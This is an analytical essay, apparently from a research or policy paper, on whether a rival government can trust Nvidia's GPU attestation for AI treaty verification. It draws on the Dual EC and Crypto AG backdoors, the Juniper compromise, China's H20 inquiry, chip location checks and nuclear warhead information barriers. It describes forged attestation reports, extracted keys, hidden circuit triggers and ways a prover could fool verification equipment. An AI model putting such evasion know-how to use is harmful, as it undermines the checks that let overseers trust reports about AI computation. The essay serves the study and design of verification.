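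Much less is known about what the NSA did with the official constants. NIST staff have said that the NSA supplied the generator, and the mathematics shows what anyone with the secret number d could do, but nobody has published d. The NSA might have thrown d away after creating Q, although its refusal to let anyone generate Q openly makes that hard to believe. The claims that the agency kept d and that it used d are both inferences. The motive for a March 2007 revision is also an inference. The revision made the attack work in many cases where extra input to the generator had blocked it. NIST's official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that the NSA wanted its back door repaired, but labels this a theory.

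A later attack showed that outsiders can take over a back door. In December 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which companies use for encrypted connections. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own Q and claimed that a second generator disguised the output. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that a programming error skipped the second generator, so the devices had been sending out raw Dual EC output since 2008. The unknown attackers only had to replace Juniper's Q with their own to be able to decrypt the traffic. Checkoway and colleagues don't know whether anyone ever held the key to Juniper's original Q. If a vendor builds in hidden access for its own government, B therefore also has to worry that someone else might take it over.

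### A secret design and an unexplained number

Crypto AG's algorithms were secret, and publishing them would have helped outsiders find the weaknesses. By the late 1980s the NSA was finding it difficult to devise exploitable algorithms that could survive academic scrutiny. The whole Dual EC algorithm was public, and outsiders publicly described the possible back door about a year after NIST published the standard. But they could not learn from further study of the algorithm whether anyone knew d, the secret number needed to use the back door.

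B is in a similar position with a chip vendor's root key. It can read the public key and follow every step of the checking procedure, but it can't find out who can use the matching private key. Using the Dual EC back door also leaves no trace in the generator, so the lack of known abuse is weak evidence that none has occurred, as it is with forged certificates.

Dual EC had a simple remedy, which Johnson's email mentioned and two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described in a patent application in January 2005. The designer picks a string of text as a seed, hashes it, and uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q. (If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, a fixed rule supplies the next value to try.) The designer publishes the seed and the procedure, and anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same Q. Since nobody can pick a seed that hashes to a chosen point, the designer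 would have to solve the same hard problem as everyone else to learn d. P must also come from a known source, or the designer could start with Q and choose P to match.

This remedy works because the generator runs without anyone knowing d. But someone has to know the private half of a root key, or there would be no way to certify new chips. Repeating a procedure could show that a constant wasn't rigged, but not that only honest people are able to use a signing key. Repeatable procedures do help with other parts of the system, such as the rebuildable software in Trask and colleagues' experiment and reruns of the computation itself.

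### How far the precedents go

American agencies were involved in both cases, which makes it hard for a rival of the United States to set v close to zero for an American vendor. Crypto AG was also one of several such arrangements. Crypto Museum lists companies named in unreleased CIA and BND documents, and classes three as owned by the agencies, fourteen as controlled by them and two as outside their control. The fourteen include Siemens, Philips and Motorola. The list is incomplete, and "control" is a loose term that may sometimes have meant little, but the list suggests that governments routinely approached suppliers and that most cooperated.

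None of this is evidence that anyone has altered a current AI chip, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors. The products were different, and the aim in both cases was to read other people's messages. The precedents therefore give more direct support to A's fear that foreign chips will leak its secrets than to B's fear of forged reports. They can still justify B's refusal to rely on those reports, because refusing takes less evidence than accusing Nvidia would. NIST confused these two standards of evidence in its 2007 reply to Schneier, when it treated the lack of evidence that anyone had the secret numbers as a reason to keep recommending the generator. That lack of evidence was a good reason only for not accusing the NSA of having them.

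A stronger reply is that a vendor with customers all over the world has too much to lose by tampering. Crypto AG's end partly supports this. After the operation was revealed in 2020, Switzerland suspended the export licence of the company that had taken over Crypto AG's products. That company, a new firm with no known part in the operation, soon planned to lay off 83 of its 85 staff. But this punishment came half a century after the CIA and BND bought Crypto AG. Argentina kept buying Crypto AG's machines even after the Falklands War of 1982, when it learned that the British had been reading its messages, because the company's mathematician persuaded Argentine officials that only some older voice equipment was at fault.

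Crypto AG's owners also cared more about intelligence than about sales, and Nvidia's shareholders presumably don't. RSA is a closer comparison because it was an ordinary company with a reputation to protect, yet it made Dual EC its default. It may not have known what it was distributing. Fear of losing business restrains only the people who know about the tampering, and there may be very few of them. When Motorola developed a rigged algorithm for Crypto AG, even Motorola's chief executive heard a cover story about who owned Crypto AG.

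The vendor's fear of losing customers also gives B less protection from a forged certificate than from a back door in every chip, because other customers would never see a certificate forged only for B.

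## China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chip

In July 2025 China's internet regulator asked Nvidia whether somebody abroad could track or shut down the H20, a chip it makes for Chinese customers. The regulator was worried about chips inside China, much as Crypto AG's customers had reason to worry about the cipher machines in their embassies. It did not ask whether Nvidia could forge a signed report from a chip outside China, which is what B has to worry about when it checks A. The two worries are now harder to separate because Nvidia uses attestation to help enforce American export rules.

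### A tracking bill and a summons

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to stay within the limits. 德正 (2025) reported for the German broadcaster DW that the H20 had only 15–30% of the performance of an H100 but brought in 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. Washington stopped the sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then relented in July.

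Some American lawmakers wanted a way to track AI chips because smugglers evade export limits. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed that the Commerce Department require a location check in every AI chip under export control, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions a similar plan from Representative Bill Foster, now a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act.

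The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the CAC told Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC claimed the H20 has a backdoor, which goes further than asking Nvidia to explain a risk.

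Neither ground is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. If anything, a bill to make tracking compulsory suggests the American government did not yet have it. But Beijing could learn from the bill what some American lawmakers wanted from the vendor. The point about mature technology has some basis, since a chip that can sign reports with its own key already has much of what a location check needs.

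Nvidia immediately denied the allegation. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply. Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* quotes it: "There are no back doors in Nvidia chips. No kill switches. No spyware." The reply also addressed American commentators and policymakers who had suggested putting kill switches in exported chips, which Nvidia said would give hackers a way in. Nvidia said there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

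Nvidia's denial should do little to change Beijing's suspicion, because a vendor with a backdoor would deny it just as firmly as a vendor without one. Thubron thought the denial was unlikely to convince the Chinese authorities, and their advice to buyers suggests that it didn't. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that officials had been sending companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The officials discouraged its use most strongly for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

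### How a delay limits a distance

The location check that American lawmakers have in mind works by timing a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a nonce (a fresh random number) and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 ms, the round trip was at most about 2,000 km and the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away.

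The owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Singapore and Shenzhen are roughly 2,600 km apart, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 ms to answer a server in Singapore through fibre. A reply after 10 ms rules out Shenzhen. A reply after 30 ms doesn't prove that somebody has moved the chip to China, because a slow network in Singapore could cause the same delay, but it would give investigators a reason to visit. (Radio signals cover about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a dedicated radio link could stretch the 1,000 km to 1,500.)

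Using servers in several places narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that even under the best conditions the method could hardly narrow a chip's location to less than about 20 km. An unexplained round-trip delay of 0.2 ms can cause an error of that size. The method can therefore distinguish countries, but not necessarily neighbouring data centres. It also can't find a chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet, and it doesn't show who is using the chip.

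The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A verifier with its own servers could measure that delay without Nvidia's help, but it would still rely on Nvidia's attestation to know which chip had replied. If the owner copied the chip's key into an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer in time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Nvidia could make the same deception possible by certifying a false key.

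### A chip that spies and a report that lies

The CAC suspected that an American chip in a Chinese data centre might reveal its location or its users' data, or stop working when Washington wanted it to. When China is the verifier, the chip is supposed to be in an American data centre, and China has to wonder instead whether the chip exists and whether its signed report is false.

China can partly protect itself against spying and shutdown on its own because it has the chips. Its engineers can disconnect an H20 from the internet, or route its traffic through equipment that records and filters everything. A fully isolated chip cannot report its location or receive a command to stop. The engineers can also open some of the chips and compare them with Nvidia's design documents, if Nvidia supplies them. These tests could not prove that a chip is safe, because a hidden circuit might respond to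 a particular date or a pattern in the data and make the chip fail without any outside command. The engineers might also find things they can't explain, as Gu and colleagues did on the H100. Still, tests that find nothing suspicious make the simpler kinds of spying less likely, and isolation limits the harm the rest could do.

Testing the chips would not prevent forged reports. Even if Nvidia gave the CAC every design file and Chinese engineers satisfied themselves that no Nvidia chip contains a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware, the holder of Nvidia's certifying key could still forge a report without a chip. All three of Reber's denials would remain true, because they are only about the chips. To address suspicions of forgery, China would need either evidence about who can use the key and what they have signed with it, or a check that doesn't rely on the key, such as an independent rerun.

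Beijing publicly voiced the suspicion about spying and shutdown. The CAC's summons concerned tracking, remote control and the protection of users' data. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" when he criticised American chip policy in November 2026. His complaint was about trade and the reach of American law, not attestation.

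Beijing has had little reason to bring up forged attestation reports, because no agreement yet requires it to rely on attestation, so its silence doesn't show that it would accept such reports. If its worry about the H20 was sincere, it would be odd for it to trust Nvidia about a key it can't see after refusing to trust the company about chips it can open and test.

### The H200 and Beijing's motives

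Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to discourage the H20. The case of the H200, a more powerful chip, helps in judging how much each motive mattered.

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when they entered the country for testing.

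The testing rule can't have reassured anyone in Beijing who was worried about tampering. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so under the rule each chip passes through the United States on its way to China. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tampered with the chips there, but the detour adds an opportunity to do so, and a buyer can't easily rule out that it happened.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports. By November 2026, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report, attributes the restrictions to China's wish to depend less on American technology.

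Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and other licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. A day before the announcement, the Commerce Department had published rules to prevent Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

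Beijing most likely had a real but moderate suspicion of Nvidia's chips, which also suited its industrial policy. It let its largest internet companies install tens of thousands of H200s, which it would hardly have done if it were convinced that the chip was an American spying device. But the 2025 notices were strictest about government and security work, where a leak would do the most damage, and a policy aimed only at helping Chinese chip makers would not need that distinction.

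The mixture of motives is itself a problem for a treaty. A government that does not want to accept attestation, for whatever reason, can object that it might be forged, and neither Nvidia nor Washington can prove otherwise. The evidence would have to be good enough that other countries would see this objection as an excuse.

### From optional software to a requirement

Nvidia had meanwhile built its own location check, which TRT World reported in December 2025 had been demonstrated privately by the company. The software uses the confidential-computing functions of Nvidia's newer GPUs and estimates a chip's location from the delay when it communicates with servers that Nvidia runs.

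Nvidia presented the software that month as a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs. Customers could choose whether to install it, and its source code would be open to inspection. It could read data from a GPU but could not change how the GPU worked. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware pointed out that if the software revealed smuggled chips in China, Nvidia could not use it to switch them off.

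The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, it checks GPUs through the same Remote Attestation Service that B could use. Its attestation feature works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper chips such as the H20 and H200.

Congress was also moving towards requiring location verification, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own engineers may have disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track chips. They put nothing in writing,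 and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account.

The software stayed optional for less than a year. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

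A few days later the Chip Security Act cleared the last major obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft that Newsroom America describes would let companies comply through facility inspections, written assurances or timed signals from the chips. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

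Nothing in this history contradicts what Nvidia said in 2025 about the design of its chips, but pressure from Washington changed the use of a feature that Nvidia had introduced as optional. A rival deciding whether to trust Nvidia would have to consider future uses as well as present ones. Foster told his interviewer that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect, so whoever issued the licences could stop a chip from working by withholding one. This is very close to the remote shutdown that the CAC asked about, and Reber's reply argued against anything of the kind.

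### Treaty evidence from an export-control tool

According to TRT World's December report, security specialists say that a location check can be built without weakening a chip's security or exposing customers' data. The basic method supports this claim, because the server needs only a signature on a random number and the time it arrives, so the message need not contain anything about the customer's work. The check also doesn't require the ability to stop the chip. If the software on the customer's side is open and can only read data, as Nvidia promises, the customer can examine what it sends. A Chinese data centre could compile the software itself and block all other traffic to Nvidia.

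This addresses the suspicion of spying well, as long as the customer doesn't mind revealing the location itself, but it does nothing about the suspicion of forged reports.

Using the same feature for export enforcement makes it less attractive as treaty evidence, mainly because of who sees the results. For example, in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, although American rules forbid their export to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava found the chips without a backdoor, through Nvidia's ordinary monitoring software, which data centres often leave reachable from outside, sometimes without a password.

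If a treaty required every AI chip in China to produce signed reports, each report would identify a particular GPU, and Nvidia could probably trace a smuggled one back to its first buyer. China would then have to expose its smuggling routes to American investigators or leave the smuggled chips out of its declarations. If it left them out, nobody could tell whether a missing chip was being hidden from export officials or hidden for secret AI training. An amnesty for chips already in China might solve this, but Washington would have to give up part of its export controls.

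Using the keys to enforce export controls also gives more people a reason to attack them. A smuggler who extracts a chip's key can use it in Singapore to answer location checks and sell the chip in China. If a market for extraction methods develops, it could also raise e, the chance that a prover under a treaty extracts a key unnoticed. This effect may partly reverse over time, because some smugglers' attacks will be discovered and Nvidia can then fix the weaknesses they exploited.

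When China is the verifier, the Chip Security Act alone should not raise its estimate of v by much. A public law that requires Nvidia to give the US government true information about suspected smuggling is very different from a secret order to certify a false chip. China also wouldn't have to use Washington's arrangements. It could time the replies from its own servers and check the signatures on its own computers, without Nvidia ever seeing the results. China would then mainly have to trust the certifying key.

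The American government may also become a part-owner of Nvidia, which holds that key. On 1 December 2026 the news outlet Semafor reported that Trump had privately raised the idea of the government taking a stake in the company. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* records that he had told the *New York Post* a week earlier that it was "probably not too late". He had not yet put the idea to Nvidia, and The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that it was unclear how such a deal would work.

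The US government is already Intel's largest shareholder, with about 10% of the company, and Intel's processors can supply half of the evidence in Nvidia's current system. Intel's filing describes the holding as passive, with no board seat or special right to information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Such a stake gives nobody access to a signing key, and the NSA's dealings with RSA suggest that Washington can put pressure on an American company without owning shares in it. An openly held stake would therefore add little to the government's power, but it would give a rival a simple, undisputed fact to cite when it refuses Nvidia's reports.

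## Measuring equipment for nuclear warhead inspections

Since about 1990, arms-control engineers have worked on a problem much like the one facing a government that doubts Nvidia's reports. A future treaty might require a nuclear state to dismantle warheads, and inspectors would want to confirm that the warheads are real. They can't look inside because the design is secret, so they can only measure the radiation that comes out of a closed container. One of the two rivals has to supply the measuring electronics. The state that owns the warhead, called the host, corresponds to the prover, and the inspector corresponds to the verifier.

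### A genuine reading and a kept secret

The plutonium or uranium in a warhead gives off gamma rays. A detector can count the rays at each energy, and the resulting spectrum depends on which isotopes the object contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged. The spectrum is therefore good evidence, but a rival could also use it to work out the design. The equipment must therefore satisfy both sides (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). The host must be confident that the equipment can't leak secrets, even when it malfunctions (certification). The inspector must be confident that the result comes from a true measurement and that the host hasn't rigged the device (authentication).

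Engineers try to satisfy both demands with an information barrier, a sealed system that processes the secret data inside and shows only a yes or a no. They first imagined a filter between the detector and the computer that analyses its data. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) explain in *Trusted Processor* that the data passing through the filter may still be secret, and that removing data makes the result less reliable. If the computer is inside the barrier, it can analyse all the data and output a single bit. The time the analysis takes could still reveal something about the plutonium, so their design always waits for a fixed interval before showing the answer.

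The yes-or-no result can come from two kinds of system. An attribute system checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares a measurement of the object with a stored measurement of a trusted one, perhaps a warhead that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile.

Under earlier arms treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues write in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (2001) that for warheads, protecting the design matters most, so the host has to supply the equipment. That makes authentication much harder. Glaser recalls, in an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, that Russian inspectors in the United States in the early 2000s saw only a green light, and that one of them remarked that the test proved the Americans had a green LED connected to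 a battery. He says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light whenever it wants.

An inspector could detect a device that always shows a green light by measuring an object that should fail. A hidden switch is more dangerous because the device gives correct results when the inspector tests it with known samples and a false result in the real inspection. The switch needs a hidden program or circuit that changes the result, and a signal that activates it at the right moment.

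### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built one of the earliest information barriers, CIVET, in the early 1990s. Its engineers bought the detector but designed the computer board themselves, so that an inspector could see the components and the connections between them. The computer had no operating system, and its only memory was four removable cards. One card held the program. The inspector supplied another, with a check code for every word of the program, and the board stopped if a word didn't match its code. To make sure the program came from the agreed source code, both sides would compile that code separately and compare the results byte by byte.

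*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how a Russian team led by the institute VNIIA then studied CIVET's documentation. The team considered how a cheat might interfere with each part of such a measuring system. Someone could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, or irradiate the detector through a wall to imitate plutonium. Some remedies were simple. For example, an inspector can look for a hidden battery by switching the device off and measuring whether any voltage remains. The team liked CIVET's simple hardware and lack of an operating system, but had no description of the commercial software libraries in the program. It also put off the question of where else on the board someone might hide something.

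Sandia National Laboratories, also American, developed a template system called TRIS between 1999 and 2001. It put two identical computers in a welded steel case with a thick steel plate between them. The "red" computer analysed the secret spectrum, and the "black" one communicated with the operator. The computers signalled to each other with flashes of light through pinholes in the plate. Once the red computer held secret data, it could send only numbered codes, each of which made the black computer display a fixed message.

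Inspectors had two main ways to check the device. They could scan the case for about ten minutes with an instrument that detects hidden holes and maps the random crystal patterns in the welds, which identify the case like a fingerprint. They could also enter a number, have each computer hash that number together with its own firmware, and compare the result with one from an identical processor known to be sound. The number and the hash resemble the nonce and the measurements in Nvidia's attestation, except that nobody has to trust a vendor's key. But the suspect processor computes the hash itself, so if it contained a hidden switch, it could return the right hash and still misreport the warhead.

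TRIS also signed each template so that the host couldn't later substitute another. The red computer made the signing key from two random numbers, one supplied by the host and one by the inspector, so neither could work out the key alone. The key was lost when the power went off, whereas a chip vendor has to keep its root key.

Sandia later found weaknesses in its first version. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation System* (2010), the unit that sorted the detector's pulses by energy sat outside the protective case, and one logic chip held data that the firmware check didn't cover. In the third version, the engineers turned the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, 2024).

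Kryukov and his Russian colleagues worked at the weapons laboratory VNIITF, which evaluated Sandia's processor and then started to design its own. They rejected ready-made computer cards like those in TRIS, partly because the cards have several layers of wiring and an inspector can see only the outer ones. They wrote that inspectors with full documentation will find any switch in the software. But a chip's documentation doesn't show what is actually in the silicon, and even if it did, nobody could quickly confirm its accuracy. They assumed that any chip might contain a hidden "shadow processor" and tried to block any signal that could activate it, using a shielded case and sensors that wipe the memory if they detect anything.

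The shielding can't be complete, because radiation from the object must get in. One of VNIIA's examples of a hidden trigger was a radioactive label on the object, which would make a rigged program give a false answer. A rigged AI chip could likewise be triggered by a pattern in the data it has to process, and China would have to look for hidden circuits of this kind in the H20.

### A device built in Russia and one built jointly

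In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a way to verify plutonium from weapons. Their experts specified an attribute system called AVNG. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the Americans paid for the final system and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it. *Testing the AVNG* lists the system's three lights: one for the presence of plutonium, one for a mass above 2 kg, and one for a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. *AVNG System Demonstration* (2010) reports that VNIIEF demonstrated the system to American and Russian observers in June 2009.

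AVNG had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from an unclassified sample, and a secure mode that showed only the lights. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, explain that the measuring electronics received no signal about which mode was on. A hidden switch therefore couldn't use the mode to distinguish a test from an inspection. It might still distinguish them by the object being measured, because inspectors could test the device only with unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the secret items.

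Secrecy also made ordinary faults hard to repair. Two earlier American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, where the engineers had no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues considered showing error codes to the host alone. The inspector would then need assurance that the host couldn't use the extra connection to interfere with the measurement.

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007 and first tested two prototypes in the field in June 2009 (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). They built a later device from ordinary commercial parts and published its circuit diagrams and software. This device checks whether the share of plutonium-239 is high enough for weapons, and in 2012 it measured samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland (Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015).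 The partners wrote its software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is closer to what the chip executes, to find out which is easier to authenticate.

The two governments that jointly designed the device call it a research tool and say that several factors would make it hard to use in practice. When they rehearsed an inspection at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010, the Norwegian inspectors learned so little about the building and the containers that they couldn't rule out a faked measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which friction arose even between allies, partly because the inspecting side hadn't expected to have to justify its authentication checks.

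### One altered unit among ten

Ideally, an inspector would take the measuring device apart after the measurement, but the host can't allow this because the device might still contain secrets. Instead, the host delivers several identical units, and the inspector picks one at random to use on the warhead and others to take apart. The dismantled units have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets. According to the UK government (2012), the host in the 2010 exercise supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection. Vanier and colleagues suggest the same method for individual chips.

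Suppose the host delivers ten units and has altered one. If the inspector picks one at random to use on the warhead and dismantles the other nine, the chance of catching the altered unit is 90%. In the remaining 10% of cases, the inspector uses the altered unit on the warhead. If the inspector dismantles only five, the chance of catching it falls to 50%, but the host's chance of success is still 10%, because the altered unit helps the host only if the inspector uses it.

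Dismantling very few units gives the host a reason to alter more of them. If the inspector opens only one, the host does best to alter five. The chance that the unit in use is altered and the opened one is clean is then

5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%.

If the inspector opens at least five, altering more than one unit only lowers the host's chances, and it can't do better than 10%.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises an altered unit on opening it. If the chance of recognising it is d, dismantling nine of the ten units catches a single altered one with probability 0.9 × d. An extra battery is easy to find, so d is close to 1. For a few changed transistors in a modern chip, d might be 0.1, so the inspector would catch the host only 9% of the time. If all ten units contain the same alteration and the inspector can't recognise it, random selection doesn't help. The inspector must also prevent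 anyone from swapping the chosen unit before the measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom describe guarding the equipment after authentication as elaborate and time-consuming.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to raise d by choosing a chip simple enough to check. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. The processor is so slow and simple that it has little room for a hidden backdoor. Its age also offers protection, because it is implausible that engineers in the 1970s built in a weakness that would defeat warhead inspections decades later, in a device nobody had yet imagined, and that nobody has found it since. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit.

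The researchers added two circuit cards of their own, one to power a standard gamma-ray detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. It then compares the count in each band, Mᵢ, with the count in the template, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the 12 bands.

An object similar to the reference has a low score. The two sides would have to negotiate the highest acceptable score, which the researchers arbitrarily set at 100. Their "genuine" object was a cobalt-60 source, and their "fake" was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system, and the program used only about 4,000 bytes.

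The test showed that a 6502 is fast enough, but it didn't show that the equipment would catch a skilled cheat. A host with a false warhead would try to imitate the real spectrum much more closely than the caesium source did. The argument from age also doesn't cover the new circuit cards, and it covers the processor only if the chip is in fact old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a host could put a new, altered chip in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into ways of proving a chip's age and into using X-ray microscopy to compare the chip with the known circuit. A complete comparison is conceivable because the 6502 has so few transistors.

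### From one small task to an AI chip

The 6502 is too slow to replace a GPU. It runs at about one million steps per second, while Gloria Z's calculation assumed GPUs that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even at one operation per step, the 6502 would need about 32 years to do what such a GPU does in one second. An AI chip also has billions of transistors, so an inspector who opened one would be far less likely to find a small alteration than in a 6502. Methods of inspecting modern chips may improve those odds somewhat.

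The argument from age doesn't apply well to AI chips either. Nobody in the 1970s had a reason to tamper with processors with warhead inspections in mind, but governments already had reasons to want access to a rival's computers when today's AI chips were being designed. A backdoor made for spying might also be used to deceive a verifier.

The effort to make the part that needs trust as small as possible does carry over. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a check to be reliable. In an AI data centre, the GPUs could stay outside it if a small, separate device recorded or compared their results. Cankaya proposes this division in his working paper, with fast hardware to repeat computations and minimal devices to hash, compare and control what leaves the room. An old processor could compare two hashes but couldn't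 hash a data centre's traffic. At 8 bits per step, it would handle at most 8 million bits per second, and a single modern network cable carries billions. Some of the small devices would therefore need fairly modern chips.

Cankaya's rule for those chips is even stricter than VNIITF's. He treats any processor made outside the relying party's own country as untrusted, even after inspection, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of tampering. The nuclear record supports his caution. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced any device that a host would accept near a secret object and an inspector would trust. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants were still working through warhead verification in a tabletop exercise.

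In newer designs, the host and the inspector each supply part of the equipment. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the host supply the hardware for the red side, which handles secret data, and that the inspector supply the firmware that runs on it. Each also brings its own black side, which handles no secret data. The host then knows that the hardware near its secrets has no concealed transmitter. The inspector knows which program should be running, but still depends on the host's processor to run it as written.

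AI verification has an advantage here because a computation, unlike a warhead, can be copied, so B can rerun it on its own machine instead of relying on A's. But A will not let B take that machine home once it has held A's model, because it may retain secrets, just as a detector might after measuring a warhead.

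## Proposals to make attestation acceptable to a distrustful government

A prover can obtain a false attestation report through a falsely certified key, dishonest firmware, a hidden circuit in the chip or a key extracted from a genuine chip. Researchers have proposed several fixes, but each blocks only some of these routes. Here, A is an American laboratory with Nvidia GPUs and B is China, because this is the case where the verifier can currently learn least from attestation.

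### Who approves the software and the keys

Secure boot on Nvidia's GPUs accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. If the chip checked for B's signature instead, Nvidia could not load new firmware without B's approval, so B would no longer have to worry that an order from Washington might change the firmware between inspections.

A would find this hard to accept, because B might approve firmware that copies the weights, or refuse to approve an urgent security fix. A chip could instead require signatures from both states. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose security hardware that accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

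If the quorum requires both states to sign, either can block a fix. If it requires any three of five states, three allies of A can approve firmware that B rejects. Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change the rules for later updates, so B would have to check that no update it signs removes its veto. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for verification hardware that can also enforce rules, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

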